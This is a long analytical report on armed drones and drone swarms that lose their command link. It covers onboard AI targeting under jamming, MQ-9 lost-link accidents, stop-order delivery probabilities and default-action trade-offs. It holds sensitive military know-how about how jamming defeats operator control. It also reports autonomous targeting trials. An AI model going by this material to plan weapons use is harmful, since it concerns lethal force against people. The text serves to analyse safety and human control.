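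### How much of the change jamming explains

Several accounts link onboard guidance to jamming. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones in Ukraine") (Valle, 2026) describes drones that people still fly by hand but that use neural networks to recognise objects and steer the last part of the flight. Russian developers present the Tyuvik's homing system alongside its resistance to electronic warfare. CSIS analysts judged that AI tools could guide the drones in Ukraine's Spiderweb raid to their targets if the operator lost connection, according to *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (Defense News, 2025).

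Militaries also have reasons other than jamming to move the attack decision on board. A drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect and gives the enemy no signal to trace back to the crew. A drone that finds its own targets can hunt moving vehicles hundreds of kilometres away, far beyond the reach of an ordinary radio link. Autonomy also reduces the number of people needed to fly each drone, which a jam-proof link would not do. The Harpy was already searching for radars in the 1990s, long before the current contest between drones and jammers. Jamming explains terminal guidance well, since the drone takes over where the link tends to fail. It explains area search less completely, because commanders would want the extra range and smaller crews even if the link always worked.

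The clearest recent claim that the attack decision has moved entirely on board comes from Ukraine's military. On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and others and concluded that Russia was letting AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays The New York Times. However, the investigators work for one side in the war, and it is easier to tell from wreckage what software a drone carried than whether an operator had picked the petrol station beforehand.

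Ukraine may have gone further in one trial. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test two years earlier. The drones had orders to destroy anything in a given area, not just a class of targets. Small Wars Journal calls it a one-off and reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed.

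In practice, CSIS found, Ukrainian systems with AI functions typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Drones under full human control are far more common than semi-autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds, according to the undated article *Ukranian Drones*. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use an autonomous drone from the company The Fourth Law. These could still be a small share of the hundreds of thousands of drones Ukraine uses up each month. NPR also reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI may take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027.

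Even an army with little concern for the law has practical military reasons to keep a person involved. Valle's article describes full autonomy as possibly within technical reach but hardly desirable for the armed forces. A commander who can't contact the drones can't redirect them to a more important target or update them when friendly troops have advanced into the search area.

A better link could also keep the decision with the operator. Fibre-optic cable does this for single drones, and the Switchblade's radio hops between frequencies. In the example, if the radio hopped over 79 frequencies and the receiver could also tolerate jamming 17 times as strong as the signal, as in the missile-site exercise, the link would last until the drones were about 400 m from the target. That is 16 seconds before impact, so the operator would lose only about the last second in which a stop order could work.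 The calculation assumes a jammer no more powerful than the operator's transmitter, a clear line of sight and no reactive jamming. Most cheap FPV drones have no such radio, and their makers may find it easier to add a camera and a small computer to get the drones through the last kilometre.

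## What a military drone does when its link is lost

When a drone loses its command link, it carries out a preprogrammed default action. That action could be to continue the attack, but the US military has long programmed its larger drones to leave the task, fly a stored route and wait for the crew to regain contact. The public record is fullest for three of these drones: the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven aircraft that carries missiles and bombs; the MQ-1 Predator, its smaller predecessor; and the RQ-7 Shadow, a reconnaissance drone light enough to come down by parachute.

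### From the last signal to the landing

The Shadow has the simplest procedure. Under *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a set of instructions for flying it in assigned airspace, the crew load the response into the flight plan before launch. It runs as follows:

1. The drone stops receiving the uplink, the signal that carries the crew's orders, and waits 15 seconds in case it returns.
2. It flies straight to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", no higher than 2,000 feet (610 m) above the ground.
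3. It circles there for up to an hour.
4. If the link has not returned by then, it cuts its engine and opens a parachute. The parachute system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet.

The wait keeps a drone from abandoning its mission every time a hill or a steep turn briefly blocks the signal, but it also delays the default action. The drones in the earlier example fly at 25 metres a second, so they would cover 375 metres during a 15-second wait. A drone that lost contact closer to its target than that would strike before its default action began.

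The holding point gives the crew time to reconnect and a known place to aim the antenna. If the drone must ditch, it does so at the same point, so planners can also choose where it will fall.

The MQ-9 stores a more elaborate route, called the "emergency mission", which lists waypoints with settings for each, such as the altitude and whether the aircraft's transmitters are on. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) requires pilots to check the route's status at least once an hour during flight and reroute it around bad weather, high ground, enemy threats and restricted airspace. When the aircraft is close to the ground, they must keep adjusting the route's starting point so that the aircraft would clear the terrain if it suddenly turned onto the route.

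As part of the plan, the crew also agree on a "bingo" fuel level at which the aircraft must head home, high enough for it to arrive with at least 400 pounds (180 kg) left. If the weather at the airfield worsens, they may have to add enough for four hours of circling. An MQ-9 that loses contact should therefore have enough fuel to get back, provided its stored route is reasonably direct.

### The MQ-9 that flew an old route

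On 6 May 2017, an MQ-9 crashed because its stored route was out of date. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* gives an almost minute-by-minute account.

Two crews usually share an MQ-9 flight. A mission crew, often on another continent, controls the aircraft by satellite for most of the flight, and an airfield crew controls it by direct radio for take-off and landing. At 20:03 Greenwich time, the mission crew handed the aircraft over for landing. The airfield pilot, who was new to the base and flying with an instructor, then had to replace the mission crew's emergency route with one that would keep the aircraft near the airfield.

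The pilot selected the option to send the new route and announced that it had been sent. The display briefly showed the message "Emergency Mission Transmitting", which meant only that the ground station was sending the route. The aircraft never received it, and the investigators did not explain why. The manufacturer checked the data logs and found no malfunction in the aircraft.

The pilot had two more chances to send the new route, during the descent checklist and after changing the route's altitude, but the investigators found no evidence that the pilot tried again. At 20:20, the pilot changed the starting point from waypoint two to waypoint one and told the others that the emergency mission was "good". The aircraft seems to have received this change but not the new route. Waypoint one was near the airfield on the new route but far back in the mission area on the old one.

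By then the crew had also given up the satellite link, their other way of reaching the aircraft. The pilot had begun shutting down the aircraft's satellite modem two and a half minutes after the handover. The checklist allowed this before landing but didn't require it until afterward. Airfield crews commonly did it early to get ahead on their checklists and free the mission crew for other work.

At 20:25 the aircraft was on its final approach, 6 or 7 km from the ground antennas. A second MQ-9 was preparing to taxi with its transmitters on high power. Its signal overpowered the first aircraft's downlink, which carries video and flight data to the crew, and their screens filled with static. The technicians had properly separated the two aircraft's frequencies, but interference was still common at this base.

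The uplink still worked, so the aircraft still responded to a pilot who could no longer see what it was doing. An MQ-9 flies its emergency mission only if it loses the uplink. About a minute after the screens failed, the crew followed the standard emergency procedure and switched the uplink off, expecting the aircraft to fly a route they knew. At almost the same moment, the crew of the MQ-9 on the ground confirmed by radio that they were on low power.

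The aircraft climbed past 12,500 feet and flew away from the airfield toward the first waypoint of the mission crew's old route, which went back deep into the mission area before returning. The mission crew had periodically moved the starting point forward on the way home but had left the old waypoints in place. The route also kept the aircraft's direct-radio transmitters off at the first several old waypoints, which was standard for that part of the flight.

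The airfield crew didn't know about the transmitter setting. They tried different antenna settings and a second control station, and sent commands blindly in the aircraft's direction. They then asked for a mission crew to take over by satellite, but the satellite modem was off, and only a working uplink could turn it back on. Radar operators and another MQ-9's camera tracked the aircraft as it flew with its landing gear down. It ran out of fuel and crashed at 22:38, two hours and 13 minutes after losing the downlink. Nobody was hurt, and the loss was $10.3 million.

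The investigators named the interference and the missing route as the causes, and the early modem shutdown and the leftover waypoints as contributing factors. The 2023 manual addresses leftover waypoints by requiring pilots to delete each one as they pass it on the way home, until the whole route lies within radio range of the airfield, typically 70 nautical miles (130 km).

Cutting the uplink was reasonable, and the same method could be useful in an attack. If a drone returns by default when it loses its link, the operator can recall it by switching off the transmitter, and jamming can't prevent this. However, the drone will follow its stored instructions, and the operator may be wrong about what those are.

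### When the link comes back

Regaining contact can also cause an accident. On 22 August 2023, an MQ-9 landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan lost its uplink three seconds after touching down, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The aircraft went to full power and took off again, as it was programmed to do at that speed. The uplink returned fifteen seconds after it had failed, and control passed back to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at idle from the landing. The engine dropped to idle, and the aircraft stalled and hit the runway. Nobody was hurt, but the $21.5 million aircraft was a total loss.

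The lost-link software had worked as designed. The crew should have moved the lever forward to match the aircraft's power setting, or switched off the ground transmitter so that the autopilot kept flying the aircraft. Neither the lever's position nor the 2017 route was wrong when the crews set it, but both became dangerous because the aircraft acted on them after the situation had changed.

A drone that loses its link does not always follow its stored route. In July 2011, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile was circling about 20 nautical miles (37 km) from an airfield in Afghanistan when its crew lost contact with it. It did not fly its emergency mission, which would have taken it home. Controllers began looking for it on radar three minutes later and found nothing, which suggests it may already have crashed. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of the loss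 reached no conclusion about the cause, and searchers never found the wreckage. Aviation Today reports that another Predator vanished in September 2017 after losing its satellite link.

From the control station, a drone that has lost its link looks the same as one that has crashed. An operator who loses contact with a swarm during an attack may not be able to tell whether the drones have turned back, continued the attack or crashed.

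### What happens to the weapons

The MQ-9's main safeguard is that a strike needs a crew. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the pilot squeezes the trigger and a second crew member, the sensor operator, guides the missile by holding a laser on the target. The crew must keep both the trigger and a separate "master arm" switch off until they intend to fire. If the link fails during ordinary flight, releasing a weapon would still take two deliberate actions, and nobody could take either. During a series of attacks, the U.S. Air Force lets crews leave the master arm switch on between passes in some conditions, so only the trigger action would remain.

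A brief interruption of the link can also change weapon-related settings, so during practice attacks crews must keep checking that the laser is still in training mode. After landing, every aircraft with live weapons stops so that a ground crew can make the weapons safe before it taxis back.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) offers more general advice to designers of drones and other unmanned systems. It recommends that firing a weapon require at least two separate messages in the right order, and that the drone itself not generate both. It also recommends that the drone enter a "safe state" if communications fail unexpectedly for a set time.

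The guide defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk for the task and surroundings, which does not necessarily mean disarmed. Armed weapons, for example, are unsafe in storage but safe during an attack, "except to the enemy". A drone that loses its link on the final approach could therefore stay armed and still be in a safe state under this definition. Designers who want it to disarm when the link is lost have to specify that.

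The guide also describes a drone that receives an order to fire just before its link fails. The crew have already loaded the mission and powered up the weapons, and the drone's default action is to return to base. The department advises that if the link comes back, the drone and its weapons should go to the "planned or expected state". That wording could refer to either the attack or the return to base.

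A firing order that takes effect late could do far more harm than a misplaced throttle lever. The department suggests limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid, so that an old order can expire before the drone acts on it. It also advises that a weapon with communications trouble should attack only targets that a person has already selected, which means a drone that follows this advice can still strike after losing contact.

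### Seven assumptions that a swarm may break

Lost-link procedures for aircraft like the MQ-9 depend on seven assumptions. The table shows whether each one holds for one-way drones and for a group of reusable drones, such as small bombers, that turn back together.

| Assumption | One-way drones | Many reusable drones returning at once |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is meant to fly again | Fails | Holds |
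| It has spare fuel or battery | Usually fails | Depends on distance and reserves |
| It can still navigate | Often fails under jamming | Often fails under jamming |
| The airspace on its route is clear | Fails if many turn back together | Fails unless each has its own path |
| Home is a safe place to land | Fails because of the warhead | Fails if they are armed or mistaken for enemies |
| Only a crew can release a weapon | Fails if the drone can finish the attack alone | Holds if a person must order each release |
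| One aircraft follows one stored plan | Fails in a swarm | Fails |

#### Recovery and spare range

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2007 *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* treats the intent to recover the vehicle as a fundamental feature of unmanned systems. The current edition, from 2021, calls for safe recovery only "if recovery is intended" and notes that some targets are too far away for a safe return. For such missions, it advises planners to mark places along the route where a drone can land, destroy itself or make its weapon permanently inert.

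One-way drones would need these places close together. In the example, the link fails 9 km out, when each drone has enough battery to fly another 6 km. After waiting 15 seconds, a drone can fly only about 5.6 km, so the nearest suitable place must be within that distance. The drones could not circle for an hour like the Shadow, because that would use enough battery to fly 90 km.

Even a short attempt to return can leave a one-way drone without enough battery to reach either its target or its launch site. Suppose the drones in the example fly on for 15 seconds, turn around and regain the link as they pass the 9 km mark again. In those 30 seconds they have brought their total distance to 9.75 km, leaving enough battery for 5.25 km more. The operator regains control of twenty armed drones, but the target is 6 km away and the launch site 9 km, so both are out of range.

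Reusable drones can carry a reserve for the return flight, but this reduces how far away they can attack. A drone that can fly 15 km in total and might have to turn back at the target can attack only within 7.5 km of its launch site, and less if it also has to wait or circle.

#### Navigation under jamming

A stored route is a list of positions, so it is of little use to a drone that can't determine its own position. The U.S. Air Force doesn't let an MQ-9 take off unless all its inertial and satellite navigation units are working, and the crew may continue after a failure only if at least two still work. A cheap attack drone may have a single satellite receiver or none. Jamming can also block satellite navigation and the command link at about the same time, so that the drone loses both its orders and its means of getting home.

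With the 2 percent drift assumed earlier, a reusable drone that turned back 9 km out and flew home on its motion sensors alone would be 180 m off when it reached its launch site. It might come down in a village instead of an empty field. In a swarm, a drone with a faulty position also endangers its neighbours. A U.S. Department of Defense guide gives the example of a swarming drone that loses navigation control and collides with others, and calls for separate, redundant navigation controls on each drone. These would add weight and cost to drones that are often chosen mainly for their low price.

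#### Airspace on the way back

MQ-9 pilots can plan a route around restricted airspace. Before air-to-air exercises, they must explain their emergency missions to the other crews and make sure the routes don't conflict. The Shadow stays inside airspace assigned to it. Over a battlefield, artillery fire, helicopters and other teams' drones may share the same few hundred metres of sky, and the people responsible for them may not know that a swarm has turned back.

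The drones can also get in each other's way. Twenty drones sharing one holding point could circle at different heights. Spread evenly between the Shadow's limits of 500 and 2,000 feet, they would be about 24 m apart vertically. If one opened its parachute before the drones below it did, it would fall through their altitudes. Separate holding points would be safer, but each needs its own area of empty ground.

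The drones may not turn back at the same time. Suppose eight of them fly 3 km ahead of the other twelve and lose the link first. They wait 15 seconds, then fly back along the same track, while the twelve behind them still have contact and keep flying toward the target. The two groups approach each other at 50 metres a second and meet head-on a minute later, unless the operator or their own sensors steer them apart. A simple rule, such as returning at a different height from the outward flight, would prevent this, but a procedure for a single aircraft does not need one.

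#### Landing among friendly troops

The U.S. Department of Defense recommends treating a drone that has been out of contact as unsafe until someone has verified its state. Its guide warns of drones that return with unused and possibly armed weapons. At an MQ-9 base, a trained crew can deal with one aircraft at a time. If checking a small drone took three minutes, a single crew would need an hour to check twenty. A bomber like those in the Swarmer system could return with most of its 25 bombs, and a one-way drone would return with its whole warhead. The launch site may also no longer be suitable for a return, since drone teams often have to move after launching to avoid being found.

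Friendly air defences could also endanger the drones. During the 2017 loss, controllers and another crew knew which aircraft had gone astray and could track it. Soldiers in a trench have much less information. If they see twenty small drones coming from the enemy's side, they may reasonably assume they are under attack, and a drone 500 m away flying at 25 metres a second reaches them in 20 seconds. While the link is lost, the operator can't turn the drones away or make them signal that they are friendly, and can only warn the troops by some other means, if there is time.

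This danger is inferred from how the systems work, and it is hard to say how often it would lead to friendly fire. But Jajcay's team lost some flights to its own side's jammers, even though those drones had a pilot and a team that could talk to other units. An automatic system for identifying friendly aircraft would help, but each drone would need a transmitter, and jamming might block its signal. Fixed return corridors are cheaper, but an enemy who discovered them could send its own drones through them or wait there to attack returning ones.

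#### Weapons that need no crew

The MQ-9's lost-link procedure deals mainly with the aircraft because the weapons should stay on the aircraft when no crew is controlling it. If the procedure fails, an armed aircraft flies off or crashes, which is dangerous but isn't an attack. A one-way drone is itself the weapon. Once its warhead is armed and it can steer itself to the target, it needs no further order to strike, so the attack goes ahead if the lost-link procedure fails.

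In its safety guidance, the U.S. Department of Defense prefers a human decision to fire, but it also accepts consent from software that applies criteria an operator has set or verified. It gives launch as an example of an event that can count as authorisation to fire. A drone authorised in this way keeps its permission to attack after the link fails, unless that permission has a time limit or other condition.

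A swarm of reusable bombers could keep the MQ-9's safeguard if a person had to order each release. But those orders would have to get through the same jamming that led commanders to adopt onboard targeting.

#### Twenty copies of the plan

In 2017, the emergency route on board one aircraft differed from the version on the ground. In a swarm of twenty, each drone could carry a different version, and the operator's screen could show yet another.

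Suppose twenty drones have orders to land in the same field if they lose contact. The operator learns that friendly infantry have moved into the field and sends a new landing site. Twelve drones receive it, but the leading eight are behind a hill and don't. If the link then fails, twelve drones fly to the new site and eight land, still armed, among the infantry. Similarly, if only some of the drones receive a change of altitude, two groups can end up on crossing routes at the same height.

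Partial updates can be just as dangerous. The 2017 aircraft apparently combined a new starting point with an old list of waypoints, so it flew a route that nobody had planned. A swarm's software could prevent this by accepting a plan only as a complete, numbered version. Each drone would then have to report which version it holds, because the ground station can't assume that a plan it sent has arrived. The U.S. Department of Defense advises that an operator with five drones should see the required status information for all five until the mission ends. Under jamming, though, those reports may be among the first messages lost.

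The operator could tell the drones to keep the old plan until all twenty have confirmed the new one. But the operator then has to send a final message to switch, and some drones may miss it. More repeats and confirmations make a mismatch less likely, but no number of them can rule it out if the link may fail at any moment.

Loading one plan before launch and never changing it would avoid the problem by giving all twenty drones the same instructions, but the drones would still head for the field after the infantry had moved in.

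## How a live stop order reaches a whole swarm

A live stop order could deal with a late change, such as the infantry in the landing field, if it reaches the drones in time. Makers of loitering munitions already sell single weapons that can be stopped this way. In a swarm, the order has to reach every drone, because any drone that misses it may continue the attack.

### Waving off a single munition

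Makers call an abort during the final approach a "wave-off". If the operator sees on the video that a civilian has walked up to the target, they can press a button to make the munition pull out of its dive and go back to circling. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, gathered public information on 24 loitering munitions from ten countries and found that makers or other sources credit most of them with this function. Israel Aerospace Industries, for example, advertises that the operator of its Harop can abort an attack and then attack again with the same munition. AeroVironment says in a press release carried by ASDNews, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), that Switchblade operators can abort "at any time".

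AeroVironment's patent *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* (Miralles, 2015) describes a drone with a motor, which lets it climb away from a target, resume its search and attack again. By contrast, the area a guided bomb can steer to shrinks as it falls, until it can no longer avoid the target. One of the patent's claims covers a drone that breaks off if the order arrives at least two seconds before its closest approach to the target. At the 161 km/h sprint speed listed in AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20*, a drone covers about 90 m in two seconds. The weapon in service may need more or less time than the patented design.

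Video delay and the operator's reaction time add to this. Suppose the video arrives half a second late and the operator takes another second and a half to notice a civilian and press the button. The civilian must then come into view at least four seconds before impact, when the munition is still about 180 m away. If a child steps out from behind a wall when the munition is 150 m away, the order will arrive too late even over a perfect link.

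The operator also needs a two-way link to see the child and send the stop order. The Switchblade 300's frequency-hopping radio encrypts its traffic, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300B20 Datasheet* (2025). But Bode and Watts report that the Switchblade and the Kargu-2 both rely on a line of sight to the operator, so a building or hill can cut them off during the dive.

Bode and Watts found that most makers advertise that a person must approve each target, which suggests that direct human control is still a widely accepted principle. However, at least eight of the 24 munitions appear to have target-recognition software, and Bode and Watts argue that such automation can reduce operators' tasks while increasing what they need to understand. Operators have to know what the software is likely to pick and when it tends to go wrong, and they often have only seconds to question its choice.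 Human control could then become "more nominal than meaningful". The evidence comes mostly from brochures, press releases and news reports, so it can't show how often soldiers wave off attacks or how well the wave-off function works under jamming.

### Getting one order to twenty drones

To stop a swarm, the operator has to notice the problem, decide to act and send the order. Each drone that receives the order must check that it is genuine, since an enemy able to forge stop orders could call off any attack. For this check, the ground station can attach a code calculated from the message and a secret key, along with a serial number that lets the drones recognise an old order. If both are valid, the drone passes the order to its neighbours and breaks off its attack. The check takes a fraction of a second, but getting the order to every drone is harder.

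Suppose each drone in a swarm of twenty has a 90 percent chance of receiving a single transmission of the stop order, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty receive it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. On average two drones miss the order, and about 88 percent of the time at least one armed drone continues the attack. In a swarm of five, all the drones would receive the order about 59 percent of the time.

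Repeating the order helps a great deal if each attempt is independent. The probability that a drone misses three transmissions in a row is then 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so the chance that all twenty drones receive at least one is 0.999²⁰, or 98 percent.

Under jamming, the attempts are not independent, because whatever blocked the first transmission will usually block the second and third too. A drone close to the jammer or behind a hill will probably still be there two seconds later. Suppose half of the 10 percent failure rate comes from brief interference that changes from one attempt to the next, and the other half from drones in places the order can't reach. The table compares this case with fully independent attempts.

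| Times sent | All 20 receive it, independent attempts | All 20 receive it, half the failures lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 82% | 34% |
| 3 | 98% | 36% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 36% |

After three transmissions, the chance of reaching the whole swarm is 36 percent instead of 98. Further repeats add almost nothing, because on average one drone is still out of reach. Later repeats may also be harder to receive. In the earlier example, the jamming grows about 40 percent stronger relative to the operator's signal in the 20 seconds after minute seven, as the drones fly toward the jammer.

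Jamming can also hit many drones together. If it always blocked either all twenty or none, a single transmission would reach the whole swarm 90 percent of the time and no drones the other 10 percent. On average, two drones would still miss the order. An operator who knows only that average can't tell whether to expect a few drones to miss the order or, occasionally, all twenty to miss it and attack.

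Varying the repeats of a stop order restores some of their value. For instance, the operator can change frequency or transmit from a second antenna several kilometres away, so that the jammer has to block two different paths.

The drones can also confirm that they have received the order, but those confirmations may be lost too. If each one has a 90 percent chance of arriving, the operator hears from about sixteen drones after one transmission. About half of the four or so silent drones have received the order, but the operator doesn't know which ones.

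### Passing the order from drone to drone

A swarm can also deliver the order by flooding, in which every drone that receives a message repeats it once to all the drones in range and ignores further copies with the same serial number. The message spreads without a planned route. Swarms that rely on a central controller lack this backup, and *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes them as vulnerable when some robots miss the controller's updates.

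Suppose each drone is in range of three others, and each of those links also works 90 percent of the time. A drone that missed the operator's transmission has an 81 percent chance of getting the order from any one neighbour, because the neighbour must have received it and the link between them must work. The chance of missing it from all three is 0.19³, or less than 1 percent. One transmission and one round of relaying would reach the whole swarm about 99 percent of the time, slightly better than three independent transmissions from the operator. The advantage could be much larger under jamming, because the links between drones usually keep working longer than the command link.

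Relaying takes time, however. If twenty drones share one channel and each needs a tenth of a second to transmit, a round lasts two seconds, in which the drones in the example fly 50 metres. An order may need several rounds to cross a long formation. The drones should relay the order before they turn away and keep repeating it afterwards, because a drone that has turned back and one that is still attacking move apart at 50 metres a second. If their radios reach 1 km, they lose contact within 20 seconds.

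Flooding can't carry a stop order across a gap with no working links, however many times the drones repeat it. If eight drones fly well ahead of the other twelve and only two links connect the groups, each with a 50 percent chance of working, an order received by the twelve reaches the eight 75 percent of the time.

Store-and-forward delivery can sometimes get the order to drones that are out of radio range. A drone keeps the order in memory and passes it on when it next comes into range of another drone. This works if the drones keep meeting, as they might in a search pattern, but not if the leading eight are 3 km ahead and flying straight to the target, because the drones behind fly at the same speed and never catch up. If the eight instead circle over the target area, one of the twelve could fly after them as a courier. With a radio range of 1 km, it would have to cover 2 km, which takes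 80 seconds, and the eight might attack in that time. The courier would also be a live munition flying toward a target that the operator no longer wants to hit.

Late delivery also causes problems if the operator has since changed the order. Suppose the operator aborts an attack because a bus is passing, then orders it to resume once the bus has gone. A drone might receive the second order directly and the first one later, from a neighbour that had stored it. Unless the drone compares the orders' serial numbers, it will call off an attack that the operator has just approved. An old permission to attack could also override a newer order to stop.

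### When half the swarm turns back

A stop order that reaches only half a swarm may prevent much less than half of the damage. Many swarms reassign a lost drone's tasks to the remaining drones so that its targets are still attacked. If jamming has split the network, the drones that missed the order can't distinguish a neighbour that has turned back from one that the enemy has shot down, because in both cases the neighbour goes silent and its target is still standing. They may then attack that target themselves.

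Suppose the twenty drones are attacking ten trucks, two drones to a truck, and each drone has a 50 percent chance of destroying the truck it attacks. Each truck then has a 75 percent chance of being destroyed, so the full attack would destroy 7.5 trucks on average. Now suppose a stop order reaches only the ten drones assigned to the first five trucks.

| What happens | Trucks attacked | Trucks destroyed on average |
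|---|---|---|
| No drone receives the stop order | 10 | 7.5 |
| Ten turn back, the others keep their own targets | 5 | 3.75 |
| Ten turn back, the others spread out over all the trucks | 10 | 5 |
| All twenty turn back | 0 | 0 |

Half the swarm has turned back, but the expected damage falls by only a third, and the first five trucks are under attack again. This is especially dangerous when the operator wants to spare just one truck. Suppose the operator learns that the third truck belongs to an aid agency and calls off the two drones assigned to it. Even if both turn back, a drone that missed the message may treat the truck as an abandoned task and attack it.

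To prevent this, the operator can cancel the target as well as recall the drones. Every drone that receives the cancellation can pass it on, which removes the truck from the shared list within each connected part of the swarm, but not across a split. A stricter rule would forbid drones to take over the targets of silent neighbours unless the operator confirms it. In the example, that would cut the expected damage after a partial stop from 5 trucks to 3.75. But if the order to attack still stood and air defences had shot down the same ten drones, the rule would reduce the expected damage by the same amount. Commanders who bought a swarm for its ability to absorb losses may not accept that. Another way to avoid the problem is to have permission to attack expire unless it is renewed, so that drones that receive nothing eventually stop as well.

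### Acting on an old picture

Relays and repeats add delay, so the operator may see where the drones were several seconds ago. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested how much this matters by asking 21 people to guide 40 simulated ground robots around a 100-metre square in search of hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together.

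Each person did the task under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, orders took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old, so the operator waited 20 seconds to see the effect of an order. The third had the same delays, but the screen also showed where each robot would probably be when a new order took effect.

| Condition | Targets found (of 40) | Heading orders sent |
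|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 |
| 10-second delay each way | 16.71 | 17.76 |
| Same delay with predicted positions | 18.86 | 18.86 |

The delay cut the number of targets found by about 16 percent, and the predictive display recovered most of the loss. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but 21 participants may have been too few to detect a modest difference.

Attack drones would be harder to predict. The simulated robots moved at half a metre a second, so they covered 10 m in 20 seconds. The drones in the earlier example would cover 500 m in that time, more than the distance between the last abort point and the target. The display's predictions also relied on each robot keeping its speed and heading. That is reasonable for a drone on a straight route, but the prediction would be wrong if the drone switched targets while the picture was on its way to the operator.

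The same experiment also showed that the effect of an order depends on when the swarm receives it. Each robot had an error in its sense of direction, so after a new heading order the robots set off in slightly different directions. They then kept adjusting to their neighbours' average heading until they agreed. If the operator sent another heading order too soon, the errors came back and the swarm was more likely to break up. Walker and colleagues call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone until it has settled "neglect benevolence". With the delay, people sent fewer orders and their swarms held together better, though they found fewer targets.

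An operator trying to prevent a strike usually can't wait for the swarm to settle. According to *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, a supervisor redirecting a swarm needs to understand its current state and predict how an order will change it. Both are difficult, and a stale display makes them harder. A recall that requires twenty drones to agree on a new heading is therefore a poor first order in an emergency. It would be safer to have each drone climb away or disarm independently, and to organise the return afterwards. This recommendation is an inference from the paper's experiment, which measured searching, not aborted attacks. The participants had a stop command, but they were controlling ground robots, which can stand still, while a winged drone has to keep flying.

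### Watching many drones at once

An operator with too much to watch may also miss the reason for stopping. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on offensive swarms, the effort of commanding independent robots grows in proportion to their number, and earlier research found that one person could handle eight to twelve. The Polish company WB Group claims that one operator can control ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. Bode and Watts, who report the claim, warn that supervising such a group could quickly overload the operator, especially when time is short.

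The number of drones on the screen can also change abruptly when jamming cuts some of them off or when they reconnect. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied such changes in two online experiments with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and they had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

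In the first experiment, 16 people watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. Accuracy hardly changed, but people tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than when the number had stayed the same, seemingly because the effort of following the larger group lingered. In the second experiment, 18 people watched 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. Accuracy fell below its usual level for that swarm size when the number rose by eight, and improved when the number dropped by eight. The lingering workload largely disappeared after these bigger changes.

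One of the jumps was from 12 drones to 20, the same change an operator would see if the eight leading drones in the earlier example reappeared on the display. They might well reappear just when the operator has a brief chance to send them a stop order. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about that moment, because the participants were members of the public, not trained operators, and gave no commands. As Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, software could also do most of this monitoring, for instance by reporting a missing drone automatically.

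One button can send a stop order to all twenty drones, but deciding whether to press it still takes the operator's attention. If the operator needs three seconds to check each drone's video, checking all twenty takes a minute, during which the drones fly 1.5 km. Software could shorten the search by flagging the videos that seem to show people.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical conditions for "meaningful interruption". Longo writes mainly about disaster-response swarms, but the concern applies at least as strongly to an attack. An operator who sees a child beside one of the ten trucks has to find out which drones are heading for that truck, and the swarm may reassign them while the operator is looking. With only a few seconds left, the operator may have to choose between calling off the whole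 attack and letting it continue.

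## Choosing what armed drones do when nobody can reach them

When a drone can't receive a stop order, it does what it was set to do on losing its link, and crews often choose that action from a menu. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page from a drone maker's manual, offers six choices: ignore the loss, circle, return, land, shut down the flight controllers or kill the motors. By default, the drone returns after 60 seconds without a link, and according to the manual, many local laws require a return. The company's Evo Tactical drone instead continues its mission plan by default, because crews who use its "stealth switch" expect to lose contact.

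The U.S. Department of Defense recommends that drones distinguish between planned and unexpected losses of contact. Otherwise the crew must choose between a drone that abandons every mission flown in radio silence and one that treats jamming as normal.

### Seven default actions compared

| Default action | Military cost | Danger to people below | Risk of capture | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
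| Continue to the assigned target | Lowest | Highest if the situation has changed | Low unless the warhead fails | Navigation or terminal guidance |
| Continue but take no new target | Low, but some targets survive | Mostly limited to the approved target | Higher if the target has gone | A record of the approved target and a way to recognise it |
| Hold | Delay, and often the strike | Low until the battery runs out | High over enemy ground | Spare battery and a known position |
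| Return | The strike, but not the drone | Mostly to people near the launch site | Low if the drone gets home | Battery for the trip, navigation and a clear path |
| Land | The strike and often the drone | Low on empty ground | Highest, because the drone is intact | A clear site within reach |
| Disarm and crash | The strike and the drone | Impact, and explosives left on the ground | High, though the drone may break up | A fuze that can return to safe |
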